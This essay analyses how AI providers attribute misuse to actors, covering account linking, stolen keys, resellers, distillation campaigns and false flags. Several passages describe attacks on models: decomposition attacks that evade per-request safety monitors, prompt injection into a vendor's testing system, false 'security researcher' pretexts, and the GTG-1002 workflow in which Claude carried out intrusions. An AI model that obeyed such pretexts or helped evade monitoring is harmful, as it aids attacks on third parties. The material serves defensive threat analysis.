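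Longer texts give software more evidence of authorship, but a person's style can vary between genres and over time. *When Writing Style Drifts* (Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 150,000 pairs of texts from a German fan-fiction site, where the same people write stories, reviews and forum posts. The best systems, language models trained on a mixture of all three, reached an F1 score of up to 0.77 across genres. F1 combines the share of "same author" verdicts that are right with the share of same-author pairs found. Half of the pairs had the same author, so a program that always answered "same author" would score 0.67. F1 fell by up to 0.21 as the gap between the two texts grew to as much as ten years.

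Kiefer and colleagues found no measurable drop for texts written in 2023–2025, after AI writing assistants had become common. This is mildly encouraging for investigators, but people who write fan fiction for pleasure may be less inclined than propagandists to have a model write for them.

Language models can also match accounts by what people reveal about themselves, such as their job, city and interests. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, using 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners also had accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts, then mixed those accounts with about 89,000 others. One model summarised each profile, a search found the 100 most similar accounts, and other models chose a candidate and checked it. This method found the right account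 for 45.1% of the profiles at 99% precision. An older method that compared lists of attributes found 0.1%.

How well two accounts can be matched depends heavily on how much they have in common. When Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' comments about films into two profiles, they could match only 2.8% of the users at 99% precision. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users whose profiles had one film in common and 48.1% of those whose profiles had ten or more in common.

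Most accounts on a platform don't belong to the actor under investigation, so the most relevant result is the one for rare matches. Lermen and colleagues split other Reddit users' histories into earlier and later parts, a year apart. They estimated that if only one person in 10,000 had a match, the method would find at least 9% of the true matches at 90% precision.

That estimate is based on little data. When matches are this rare, 90% precision allows only about one false match per million people who have no match, and the test included about 5,000 such people. The method must have made no false matches among them at the strictest setting. But a method with a true false-match rate of one in 5,000, which would have a precision of about 4%, would still make no false matches in a test of this size more than a third of the time.

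Matching by content also has trouble with the second relation. Two people in the same propaganda office share an employer, a city, a subject and perhaps a manager, so software that relies on such details could easily mistake a team for one person. The LinkedIn test doesn't measure this error, because its wrong candidates came from the forum's general users and not from each person's colleagues.

### From pairs to groups

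To identify an operation from pair scores, an investigator has to group the accounts. The simplest way is to link every pair that scores above some threshold and treat all connected accounts as one group, even if some are connected only through other accounts.

Suppose account A shares a payment card with B, B shares a prompt file with C, and C shares a phone number with D. Each link has a 90% chance of being right, independent of the others. This evidence connects A to D only if all three links are right, which has a probability of 0.9³, or 73%. In a chain of 29 accounts, the probability that all 28 links are right is only about 5%.

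The reliability of a group depends on how its accounts are linked as well as how many there are. If an investigator links 28 accounts directly to one known account, and each link has a 90% chance of being right, about 25 of them should be correct, and each mistake adds only one wrong account. If the accounts are instead linked in a chain, each to the one before it, a wrong link breaks the connection for every account after it. On average, only eight or nine of the 28 would be correctly connected to the known account. One wrong link can also merge two separate operations, along with everything the investigator has learned about each.

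Some methods limit this by comparing a new account with every member of a group and averaging the scores, so that a strong match to one member isn't enough. Others look for densely connected sets of accounts and separate those joined by only a few links.

*Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* tested four such methods on 172,509 anonymous chats from 25,357 users of a public chatbot, and on 3,989 anonymous sessions in which 146 developers worked with coding agents. For each conversation, precision is the share of its group that comes from the same author, and recall is the share of that author's conversations that are in the group. If a group of ten contains six of an author's twelve conversations, each of those six has a precision of 60% and a recall of 50%. The paper averages precision and recall over all conversations and combines the two averages into one score,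 which would be 0.55 for averages of 60% and 50%.

The methods scored about 0.4–0.5 on the chats and 0.45–0.6 on the coding sessions, compared with 0.1–0.3 for trivial groupings such as putting everything in one group. On the chats, simple chaining did slightly better than the more careful methods, so chaining isn't always a mistake if the threshold suits the data. But these scores are much too low for an investigator to treat the groups as finished.

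The test may understate what a provider could do. Before it began, the researchers removed chats that appeared under different identities but had the same first or last 50 characters, because most of them came from automated bots. An operation that sends one template through many accounts would produce this kind of repetition, but so would unrelated people running the same bot.

### How well the published cases hold up

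Anthropic's September 2026 report describes several groups of accounts as one operation. Outsiders can judge only the part of the evidence that it publishes.

**GTG-54006** is the closest case to one person using many accounts. According to Anthropic, a single actor in the Gaibandha District of Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake news favouring the Awami League, which lost power in 2024. A private program called "fake_news_3.py" sent requests to Claude in fixed batches, each for 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image prompts. The results moved through the same cloud folders, and a second script scheduled the finished videos on YouTube.

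This is good evidence of one operation. A private script is much rarer than a VPN exit, and the shared folders show that the accounts' work ended up in the same place. The evidence for a single person is weaker, because two or three people could use the same script and folders. Anthropic also refers to "actors" and quotes their internal communications, which suggests more than one person. The rotation favours a single user, but colleagues could also take turns with a pool of accounts.

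The accounts in GTG-84006 shared no infrastructure and showed no visible signs of coordination, which are the links investigators usually look for first. Anthropic still connected them to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group known as the MEK, and its political front. The users worked through a shared AI agent platform. Each workspace on it had its own memory files with banned words, approved sources and rules for managing accounts, and the same playbook appeared in every workspace.

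Taken together, several details strongly support one team with separate accounts, rather than strangers who shared a platform because they had bought the same product. One user loaded the MEK's founding doctrine into the agent's memory as "strategic base data" for others in the operation to reuse. A committee approved the work, and correctors passed drafts to managers. At least four of the people involved worked for the group's official media outlets. Anthropic thinks central tasking is likely but couldn't verify how much control anyone had, and a team can share methods without taking daily orders. If the investigators had relied on payment cards and network addresses, they would probably have treated these users as unrelated.

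In the **GTG-34007** case, Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two Iranian surveillance units that both built tools for a central case-management system called "Arman". One unit, with seven departments, made a web front end for Arman and analysed 155,216 tweets. The other, in the city of Qom, built tools such as a Firefox extension that collected the identities of social media users. The two units had different playbooks and, according to the report's summary of surveillance trends, shared no code or personnel.

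An investigator who grouped accounts by the system they worked on would merge the units, while one who compared code would keep them apart. Both groupings are reasonable answers to different questions. In the Diamond Model's terms, the units look like two operators with a common customer, so a name or habit found in one is weak evidence about the people in the other. Anthropic doesn't publish how the 16 accounts divide between the units, so readers can't tell how strong the links are within each. It also treats someone who cloned writers' voices for propaganda as a separate actor, despite being in the same place as one of the units, so location alone evidently wasn't enough to merge them.

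In GTG-27005, the link between the accounts is weak evidence of who took part in the misuse. Anthropic associated nine accounts with a group in Russia that was developing software for a swarm of attack drones, but eight of them were used only for ordinary freelance work. Anthropic judged that the group was a small freelance team with both civilian and military projects. That fits the pattern, but Anthropic doesn't explain how it connected the accounts or how many people used them.

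The published evidence shows weapons work in only one of the nine accounts. The other eight could belong to colleagues who knew nothing about the drones, or to the same engineers working on different jobs. An investigator who reported all nine accounts as part of a weapons project would be overstating the evidence.

The evidence for a single actor is weaker in GTG-14021. Anthropic uses the word "actor" for the whole case but describes three users: an analyst connected with a municipal cyber police unit, a police academy student and a local state security bureau. All three used Claude to monitor people whom the Chinese authorities consider a threat to stability. Anthropic reports links between them but names only one specific technical link, a commercial VPN exit that appeared for two of the three users.

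With the ratio of 20 from the worked example, a shared exit would raise a prior of 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 500. That prior may be too low for two users who both do surveillance for Chinese local authorities. If it were 1 in 50, the exit would raise it to 29%, but the comparison group would also have to change. Claude isn't available in China, so users there have to hide their location, and many may choose the same few services. A shared exit is less surprising among them, so its ratio might be 3 instead of 20, which would give about 6%.

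Their common mission is only weak evidence that they worked together, because many Chinese police and security offices do this kind of work. The published evidence therefore supports treating them as three separate users with similar jobs, though the links that Anthropic left out might show that they were one team.

The company was more definite about GTG-14022, another Chinese surveillance operation. It connected two clusters of accounts through shared infrastructure and had high confidence that they belonged to the same actor. It doesn't specify whether the infrastructure was a private server or another commercial VPN, so readers can't tell how strong the link is.

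**GTG-50014** is the loosest grouping to be called one operation. It covers several groups of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One French-speaking operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps to search them for passwords and keys. Another affiliate broke into a software provider and took data from about 200 of its customers. Anthropic acknowledges that the affiliates look disparate and seem to have their own tools and workflows, but concludes from their approaches and objectives that they are part of the same overall operation.

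Shared approaches and objectives are weak grounds for treating the affiliates as one operation. The shared sequence runs from harvesting credentials to stealing data and demanding payment, and the same report describes much of it as typical of opportunistic criminals. These similarities would not meet Mandiant's standard for an uncategorised group. The affiliates could still be working together, since criminal collectives often have loose membership and Anthropic may have seen messages or payments that it didn't publish. But from what it did publish, the case looks like several actors with a suspected common affiliation.

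### An overlap that OpenAI judged insufficient

In *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), OpenAI accepts one link and rejects another in the same case. In June 2026 the company described a campaign it called "Tech and Tariffs", in which a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, produced comments and cartoons criticising American tariffs and technology policy.

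An X account that posted one of these cartoons had also posted images about the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos. Accounts from an earlier Chinese campaign, Operation "Nine-emdash Line", had shared the same images. OpenAI called this overlap "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection", although it added to an impression of related activity on X. The caution makes sense because anyone who sees an image on X can copy it, and people who want to promote the same message have a reason to. The probability that unconnected accounts share an image, *u* in record linkage, is therefore high.

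OpenAI did think that the campaign was probably connected to a second set of X accounts, which falsely claimed that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data. None of these accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so the company had to rely on what they did in public:

- They repeatedly interacted with the "Tech and Tariffs" accounts and reposted a text that one of the banned ChatGPT users had generated.
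- Accounts from both sets quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours.
- Every account that quoted that post appeared to be fake. All dated from late 2025 and had few or no followers.

The reposts are better evidence than the Marcos images, because few genuine users would come across accounts with hardly any followers, let alone promote them repeatedly. The check on everyone who quoted the post also matters, because the timing would mean much less if hundreds of genuine users had quoted it too. The accounts' age and lack of followers are weaker evidence, since a seller who creates fake accounts in bulk could supply both campaigns with similar accounts. But a shared seller wouldn't explain why the accounts promoted each other. "Likely part of the same network" seems about right.

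The same report keeps "Tech and Tariffs" separate from a second cluster, "Data Center Bandwagon". Both sets of users wrote in Simplified Chinese, connected through VPNs, posted on X about American technology policy and harassed Chinese dissidents. These broad similarities would fit many Chinese influence operations. OpenAI linked "Data Center Bandwagon" to a private company that probably worked for provincial governments, while the language in "Tech and Tariffs" was more typical of people in China's public security system.

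A shared target is equally weak evidence. The "Data Center Bandwagon" users tried to insult the dissident known as Teacher Li, and the GTG-14021 users used Claude to monitor X accounts including his. He is such a prominent critic that unrelated state bodies and contractors would likely take an interest in him.

### When the accounts leave no usable link

Linking accounts helps prevent harm as well as name actors. A user can divide a harmful project into requests that each look innocent, and a safety system that judges one request at a time may allow them all. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that providers need monitoring that considers a user's requests over time. They found early versions promising, but their approach assumes that each user has a stable account or other identifier.

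*TwinGate* (2026) tries to avoid that assumption by looking for related requests in mixed traffic from users it can't trace. It reports substantially better results than earlier defences.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, are less optimistic. They point out that a group of requests that looks like one user to the provider "may split one actor or merge unrelated users". Their test used 91 harmful tasks and 11,393 innocent requests for the same kinds of help. A defence was allowed to block at most 1% of those innocent requests and 0.5% of ordinary traffic. All ten defences they tested either failed to stop the misuse or blocked too much. They also ran an adapted version of *TwinGate* under the same conditions.

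The limits are strict, but a large provider would need something like them. If it handled ten million innocent requests a day, blocking even 0.5% would mean 50,000 wrong refusals. Sun and colleagues conclude that an effective defence needs additional evidence or controls, such as reliable links between identities or measures that make new identities harder or more expensive to create.

Their result applies to accounts that a provider has no reliable way to connect. The actors in Anthropic's cases were less careful. The Bangladeshi operation used the same script through 29 account changes, and the MEK's users followed the same playbook while avoiding common infrastructure. But these are only the operations that investigators pieced together. If nobody had linked the 29 accounts, they would have looked like 29 small cases, and some might never have attracted attention.

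## When the evidence points to the wrong party: stolen keys, resellers and false flags

Investigators who group accounts into operations usually assume that the same actor registered an account, wrote its prompts and wanted the results. That holds for most customers' accounts, but not for one whose credentials were stolen or one that an intermediary uses to send other people's requests. Such an account contains genuine evidence about the wrong person. Users can also plant false evidence.

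### Stolen keys

According to Anthropic, someone who steals an API key can sell it, use computing power at the owner's expense, and disguise their activity, because it appears to come from the owner.

GTG-50029, the French-speaking hacktivist who broke into at least 14 organisations, ran a month-long campaign in spring 2026 entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist found keys that customers had accidentally made public and spread the work across them, so the requests blended in with the owners' traffic.

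Suppose one of those keys belonged to a German retailer whose customer-service program sends 9,900 requests a day, and the hacktivist added 100. The registration, payment card and contract describe the retailer. So do the account's main language, busiest hours and usual network addresses, because the retailer sends 99% of the traffic. An investigator who profiled the whole account would learn almost nothing about the hacktivist.

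The investigator therefore has to compare sessions, or even single requests, to work out which came from the same actor, regardless of the key used. The hacktivist's sessions might share a list of political targets and a home-made tool that never appear in the retailer's sessions.

Individual sessions are harder to match to an actor than whole accounts. In the earlier record-linkage example, ten of 100,000 accounts belonged to the actor, so the odds for any one account were about 1 to 10,000. Now suppose those ten accounts are stolen, every account has 50 sessions, and the actor ran only five of the sessions in each stolen account. The actor then ran 50 of five million sessions, so the odds for any one session are about 1 to 100,000. The shared VPN exit and rare prompt file that made a match 91% likely for an account would make it only 50% likely for a session. A session also contains less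 text to compare.

GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking actor that used to break into hotel-booking and payment platforms, slipped malicious instructions into an AI vendor's automated testing system and stole the keys it held for several model providers. If that system ran on Claude, Anthropic would have seen the activity coming from the vendor's own account, even though an intruder had written the instructions.

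The actor then automatically switched from its own keys to the vendor's and used them to attack both the vendor and unrelated targets. Probing a company's systems with the company's own key could easily pass for an authorised security test. The attacks on unrelated targets are better evidence that the keys were stolen.

A switch like this can also help an investigator. If work stops under one key and resumes under another with the same targets and half-finished results, the same actor probably wrote both sets of requests, even though the keys have different owners. Anthropic doesn't explain how it told the thieves' requests apart from the owners' in either case.

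Owners may also falsely claim that someone stole their key. The owner's private business files in the malicious sessions would count against such a claim, but not decisively, because a thief could have taken the files too. Some ShinyHunters affiliates, for example, took AI keys while inside victims' networks.

Sometimes a program sends requests to a model without anyone at a keyboard. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes HONESTCUE, malware that prompts Google's Gemini model to write some of its code while it runs. These requests would normally come from the infected computer, so an investigator who traced the network address would find a victim.

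### Resellers and relays

A reseller can let many unrelated people use one account without stealing anything. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market that gives people in China access to American models. Some businesses create accounts, others handle payment, and "transfer stations" pass customers' requests to the model. The customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, some of whom pay 70–90% less than the official price. Buying from a reseller is therefore weak evidence of malicious intent.

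Stolen accounts also supply this market. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-50021 sold cheap access to what it claimed was Claude, secretly gave customers a different model, and stole their Anthropic logins to sell to other resellers. The people who later used those logins may have thought they were buying ordinary discounted access.

An investigator who finds a relay has to separate four roles: who created the account, who relayed the requests, who wrote them, and who benefited. The table lists these roles for four of Anthropic's cases. The entries for account creators are partly inferred, because Anthropic seldom identifies who registered an account.

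| Case | Account creator | Relay | Requester | Beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-50029 | Legitimate customers | The hacktivist's own software | The hacktivist | The hacktivist |
| Virus research | Probably a reseller or account farm | A reseller | More than a dozen unrelated customers | For one request, a state-associated laboratory |
| Alibaba's account pools | Probably proxy services | Proxy services | Operators affiliated with Alibaba, but also DeepSeek and Xiaomi | Each company's model development |
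| Moonshot's customer requests | Probably a proxy service | Moonshot, then a proxy service | Moonshot's customers | The customers, who got answers, and Moonshot, which got training data |

More than a dozen unrelated customers shared the virus research account, which at first looked like a single user's. They exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days, and one of them spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes the smallpox virus. Somebody had created the account from a random email address shortly before using it, and its operator logged in through proxies that a banned account farm had also used.

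The shared proxies are evidence about the reseller rather than the scientist. Among the customers, the application is evidence only about the virus laboratory, so an investigator who treated the account as one person would wrongly attribute a dozen strangers' work to the laboratory.

The same problem can arise with companies as well as individuals. Anthropic found that some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so the account alone doesn't show which company sent a request. The investigator needs evidence in the request itself. Alibaba's software added a fixed prompt to each of its requests, which would identify them as long as the other companies didn't use the same prompt.

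In the Moonshot case, the company sent Claude requests that some of its customers had written. Anthropic reports that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, silently forwarded these requests and displayed Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them. Over ten days it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of them apparently in Singapore and Japan. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, too few to make any one account stand out.

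One of these customers, who Anthropic thinks was likely affiliated with China's military, uploaded surveillance data on one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. The customer was responsible for the surveillance but thought they were using Kimi. Moonshot was responsible for sending the data to Claude. To Anthropic, this would look like a military user who had got round its ban on access from China.

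DeepSeek did much the same with selected customers, including an IT operator working with data from an agency of Russia's defence ministry. The operator's files reveal a lot about who wrote the requests, but they would mislead an investigator trying to find out who had obtained the Claude accounts.

### Naming the companies behind distillation

Moonshot and DeepSeek also saved some of the answers to train their own models. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Companies often distill their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from distilling Claude.

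Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed three campaigns to Chinese companies with high confidence. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The evidence it described included network addresses, request metadata (information sent with a request, other than its text), infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors.

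The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic, and metadata led to specific researchers at the company. Metadata in the Moonshot case matched the public profiles of senior staff at the company. MiniMax's campaign fitted the company's public product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

Shared payments and synchronised traffic are good evidence that the same operator runs a group of accounts, but a reseller's accounts would look the same whoever its customers were. Metadata that matches accounts to a company's named staff is much better evidence that the company was involved. Employees might buy access for their own programming, so the content of the prompts matters too. Anthropic saw huge numbers of similar prompts aimed at a few abilities, which makes little sense as personal use. But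 it didn't publish the metadata, so outsiders can't tell whether a "match" meant a full name or something vaguer.

The quick move to a new model is weaker evidence, since any competitor or data seller would want the newest outputs. The fit with MiniMax's plans is more specific evidence, although those plans were public.

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic named seven companies, again with high confidence.

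| Company | What Anthropic reports | Exchanges counted in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Collected Claude's reasoning to train its Qwen models | Over 151 million, May–July |
| Moonshot | Passed customers' requests to Claude and saved some of the exchanges | Over 23 million, May–July |
| DeepSeek | Did the same with selected customers | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Collected Claude's reasoning and used Claude to clean it for training | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
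| Xiaomi | Replayed its own customers' sessions through Claude | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| SenseTime | Bought other people's exchanges from data vendors | Not given |
| MiniMax | Set up a reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect exchanges | Not given |

A company can use Claude's outputs without having sent the requests that produced them. SenseTime, for example, benefited from exchanges that strangers had started and that intermediaries had recorded and sold. A data vendor could also run a campaign on its own initiative and find a buyer afterwards. So an investigator has to ask whether each company sent the requests, commissioned them or bought the results.

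A provider can sometimes see where the data went. SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, which is very direct evidence. Alibaba used Claude to help build its training systems, which may be how Anthropic knows that the exchanges went into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, though Anthropic doesn't say how it knows.

It also doesn't say how it discovered that Moonshot was forwarding customers' requests. In principle, a provider could test for such forwarding by typing a unique sentence into Kimi and checking whether it arrives at Claude.

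The published figures for Alibaba are hard to reconcile. Uren reports that Anthropic, in a June letter to American lawmakers, counted 28.8 million exchanges and more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The September report covers a longer period and a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, which could explain its much higher total. But it describes a main pool of only about 5,000 accounts and a second pool of unstated size. Accounts may have been counted differently in the two documents, or the second pool may be large.

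Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that researchers and private companies around the world had tried to copy Gemini, including in one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, but it did not name any of them.

### How the companies and China responded

The accused companies have said very little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* covered the February accusations. Alibaba hadn't answered a request for comment in June, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) says that after the September report, Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg and DeepSeek didn't reply to a request sent outside office hours. Companies stay silent for many reasons, so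 this is weak evidence either way.

China's government has said more. On 9 September, the day before Anthropic's report, the commerce ministry rejected a similar accusation by several American agencies. It called the claims groundless and said distillation was a common, neutral practice that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). After Anthropic published its report, the foreign ministry said it firmly opposed distortions of fact and smears against China (Now財經, *【AI大戰】Anthropic:阿里「蒸餾」攻擊最猛烈 月之暗面借Claude「過橋」*).

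The defence of distillation doesn't rebut the attribution, because a particular company could have used fraudulent accounts to distil a model even if the practice is normal. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told Bloomberg that Anthropic distils its own models too. The denial does address who was responsible, but the ministry's reported comments include no evidence against any particular claim.

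China's internet regulator began investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over the alleged leak of customers' data to Claude, according to unnamed people cited in The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. The investigation suggests that part of the Chinese state thought the allegation plausible enough to check, though it doesn't show that the allegation is true. The results could be useful evidence because the regulator can demand the companies' own records.

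An American accusation in July had less published support. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Outside researchers pointed to the lack of evidence, and some emphasised the technical innovations in Moonshot's Kimi K3 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). The innovations are a poor rebuttal, since a company can design a model well and also train it on someone else's outputs. The lack of evidence is a stronger objection. Anthropic's September report gives far more detail about Moonshot, but the only Claude model it names in that case is Opus, so it doesn't settle the claim about Fable.

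Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, which is a reason for it to publish more of its evidence. I find the February links to named staff and the evidence from SenseTime's own software the most persuasive. The evidence is weakest on how much Claude's outputs improved each company's models, which no one can determine from request logs alone.

### What intrusion analysts do about shared infrastructure

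Security companies have dealt with versions of the reseller problem for years. They put little weight on a shared hosting address when attributing an attack, and a shared account farm deserves the same caution.

Relay networks are a closer parallel. In 2024, Mandiant described networks of hijacked routers and rented servers that several Chinese espionage groups used to hide where their traffic came from. Contractors ran some of these networks, so an address in one of them might identify the contractor but not the spies. Mandiant recommended tracking each network separately from the groups that used it.

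AI providers could do the same by giving a reseller one label and each customer another. They would have an advantage over Mandiant because they can often read the requests and tell customers apart by content. But the reseller replaces the customer's address, payment details and registration with its own, so a customer who sends only short, ordinary requests may leave nothing to identify them.

Shared methods also make attribution harder, as the ShadowPad backdoor does for malware analysts. DeepSeek and Moonshot used the same technique to recover reasoning that Claude normally hides. They may have copied it, bought it from one supplier or discovered it separately. Anthropic sensibly tracks them as two groups.

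### Olympic Destroyer

Olympic Destroyer is the best-known attempt to frame someone else for an intrusion. On 9 February 2018, as the Winter Olympics opened in Pyeongchang, South Korea, this malware disabled the organisers' servers. Wi-Fi failed at the stadium, the official website went offline, and some spectators couldn't print their tickets.

Within days, researchers had noticed resemblances to malware from three countries. Some of the code looked like tools used by Chinese groups. The method of stealing passwords resembled one in NotPetya, a destructive 2017 attack that Western governments blamed on Russia's military. The routine for wiping files resembled one from Lazarus, a North Korean group.

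The strongest clue pointed to Lazarus. Microsoft's programming tools add a small record, the Rich header, to the programs they build, listing the tool versions the programmer used. The security company Kaspersky found that the header in an Olympic Destroyer file was identical to one in earlier Lazarus malware and matched nothing else in its collection. Most programmers never look at this header, so forgery seemed unlikely.

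Kaspersky then compared the header with the rest of the program. The header listed tools from the late 1990s, but the program contained traces of much newer ones. Somebody had copied the header from Lazarus malware. The intruders' behaviour on a victim's network in South Korea didn't fit Lazarus either.

This removed the best evidence against North Korea without identifying the real attacker. Michael Matonis, an analyst at FireEye, studied malicious documents that the intruders had sent before the attack. The infrastructure behind the documents eventually led him to a domain that intruders had used against American election bodies in 2016. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged six officers of GRU Unit 74455, part of Russian military intelligence, with this attack and several others.

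The possibility of forgery limits how much any match can prove. Suppose a header matches Lazarus malware by accident once in a million programs, but one in 500 attacks by other groups deliberately copies it. The match then has a likelihood ratio of at most about 500, not a million. The analyst has to estimate how often other groups forge a trace as well as how often it matches by accident.

Falsely claiming responsibility for an attack is easier than forging code. After intruders stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover in 2025, a group that called itself Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters claimed the attack and posted screenshots of internal systems. The name suggested Western teenagers. According to Uren, the New York Times later attributed the attack to Russian hackers whom Microsoft was already tracking, but it didn't establish whether the first group had also broken in or was a front. The screenshots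 were good evidence that somebody had access to the systems, but anyone who obtained them could have posted them.

### Whether prompts are harder to fake

A provider might hope that prompts are more honest than malware. The argument has two premises:

1. The actor needs useful answers, so they have to describe the task truthfully.
2. The actor doesn't expect an investigator to read the prompts, so they have no reason to plant clues.

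If both are true, people should forge evidence in prompts less often than in malware, which defenders are almost certain to examine.

The first premise works well for some details, such as a list of targets, which would be no use to an actor if it were false. An unidentified actor used Gemini to look for particular email addresses and account credentials. Shortly afterwards, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw the actor target all of those accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector.

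But an actor only has to be truthful about details that affect the answer. APT31, a Chinese group, falsely told Gemini that it was a security researcher trying out a tool, then asked for help analysing the weaknesses of real American targets. A user can get a software flaw explained without naming their real employer, and naming a false one could even produce a more useful answer if the model might refuse to help an attacker. The user who posed as an American defence manufacturer in the GTG-17001 case had the same incentive to lie. The need for useful answers therefore gives analysts a reason to trust a target list but doubt a stated employer.

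Role-play can completely hide a user's purpose. In April 2026, a Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake people on dating apps, a case that Anthropic labels GTG-15001. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion chatbot, and no single conversation showed that the studio was deceiving its users for money. Role-play can also make an innocent user look like a threat actor. A novelist, for example, may write hundreds of prompts in the voice of a Russian hacker.

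Some users also accept less precise work. A researcher who was redesigning toxins had Claude help write progress reports and told it to keep the descriptions of certain proteins vague. The researcher may have wanted to hide the proteins from the reports' readers rather than from Anthropic, but the prompts still didn't fully describe the work.

Language is easier to fake than it used to be. Google Threat Intelligence Group notes that models can largely remove the awkward grammar that once exposed phishing emails. An actor could also use another model to translate their prompts, but they would have to do so every time, even when pasting in an error message or angrily correcting a mistake. Language is more useful as evidence in a long record than in a short one because a single slip could reveal the actor's own language.

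The second premise has weakened as providers publish more. Their reports since 2024 explain which clues exposed actors, and a careful actor can read those reports. Someone who learns that branded footers helped expose Iranian propaganda offices could add another institution's footer to their own documents. Some actors clearly expect providers to examine their activity. The platform that served life-science researchers used a zero-retention service to hide their prompts, and the companies that distilled Claude changed their methods as Anthropic improved its defences.

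People who expect their prompts to be read usually have a reason to hide, and only occasionally a reason to frame someone else. Framing another party convincingly requires knowledge of that party and a lot of consistent material. A state agency could do it, as the GRU's copied header suggests. Published cases can't show how often people plant false flags in prompts, because a successful one would appear in a provider's report as an ordinary attribution to the wrong actor.

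Providers can use Kaspersky's method and compare an obvious clue with details that the user probably didn't think about. If someone claims to work in an Iranian government office, the provider can check whether folder names, software errors, colleagues' corrections and reactions to local events fit that claim over several months. A long project contains thousands of such details, and a forger would have to get nearly all of them right, but an hour of requests through a reseller may contain almost none.

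## Naming the organisation or state behind an operation

After linking a set of accounts, investigators may try to name the party responsible. "Russia did it" can mean that the users were in Russia, that they were Russian, that they worked for a Russian organisation, or that the Russian state directed them. Investigators need separate evidence for each claim.

In GTG-04001, for example, Anthropic found a Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, who produced daily propaganda for a local radio station and made it look like the station's own work. Anthropic concluded that this person was the local media coordinator for Politology, the influence branch of the Russian mercenary group Wagner and its successor, Africa Corps. The claim that the Russian state directed the operation also relies on an assessment that Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, took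 control of Politology in late 2023.

Living in a country is weak evidence of working for its government. The freelance drone engineers in GTG-27005 were based in Russia, and Anthropic assessed that they had ties to a regional university, but it didn't consider them a Russian state entity. They claimed to have received money from Russia's defence ministry and other state funders, which would mean the state sponsored a project by people it didn't employ, but Anthropic couldn't verify the claim.

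An operation's message doesn't show who paid for it either. Anthropic traced about 70 fake local news sites, a case it labels GTG-54002, to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The sites' 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo typically supported its government. That government might have been the client, but a mining company or a wealthy supporter could have bought the same articles. Anthropic couldn't confirm who the clients were and found no evidence that any government directed the work.

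### The GTG-1002 case

The best-known dispute over naming a state concerns GTG-1002, the group behind a largely automated espionage campaign in 2025. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September, according to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

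The operators had built a framework around Claude Code and connected it to ordinary security tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of giving models access to other software. An attack went roughly like this:

1. A human entered a target. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing the target's defences.
2. The framework split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless individually. Claude mapped the target's network and looked for weaknesses.
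3. Claude wrote and tested an exploit, and a human approved its use.
4. Claude collected passwords and certificates and tried them on other systems. Humans decided whether it could enter the most sensitive ones.
5. Claude searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value. A human approved what to steal.
6. Claude documented everything, so another operator could take over. Anthropic saw signs that the group later handed its access to other teams.

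Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a human spent two to ten minutes on the same task. Claude also reported passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

The full report calls the group Chinese and state-sponsored but gives no confidence level and none of the evidence behind the attribution. Anthropic stated "high confidence" elsewhere, as quoted by the technology news site The Stack.

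Jacob Klein of Anthropic gave some of the reasons in an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*:

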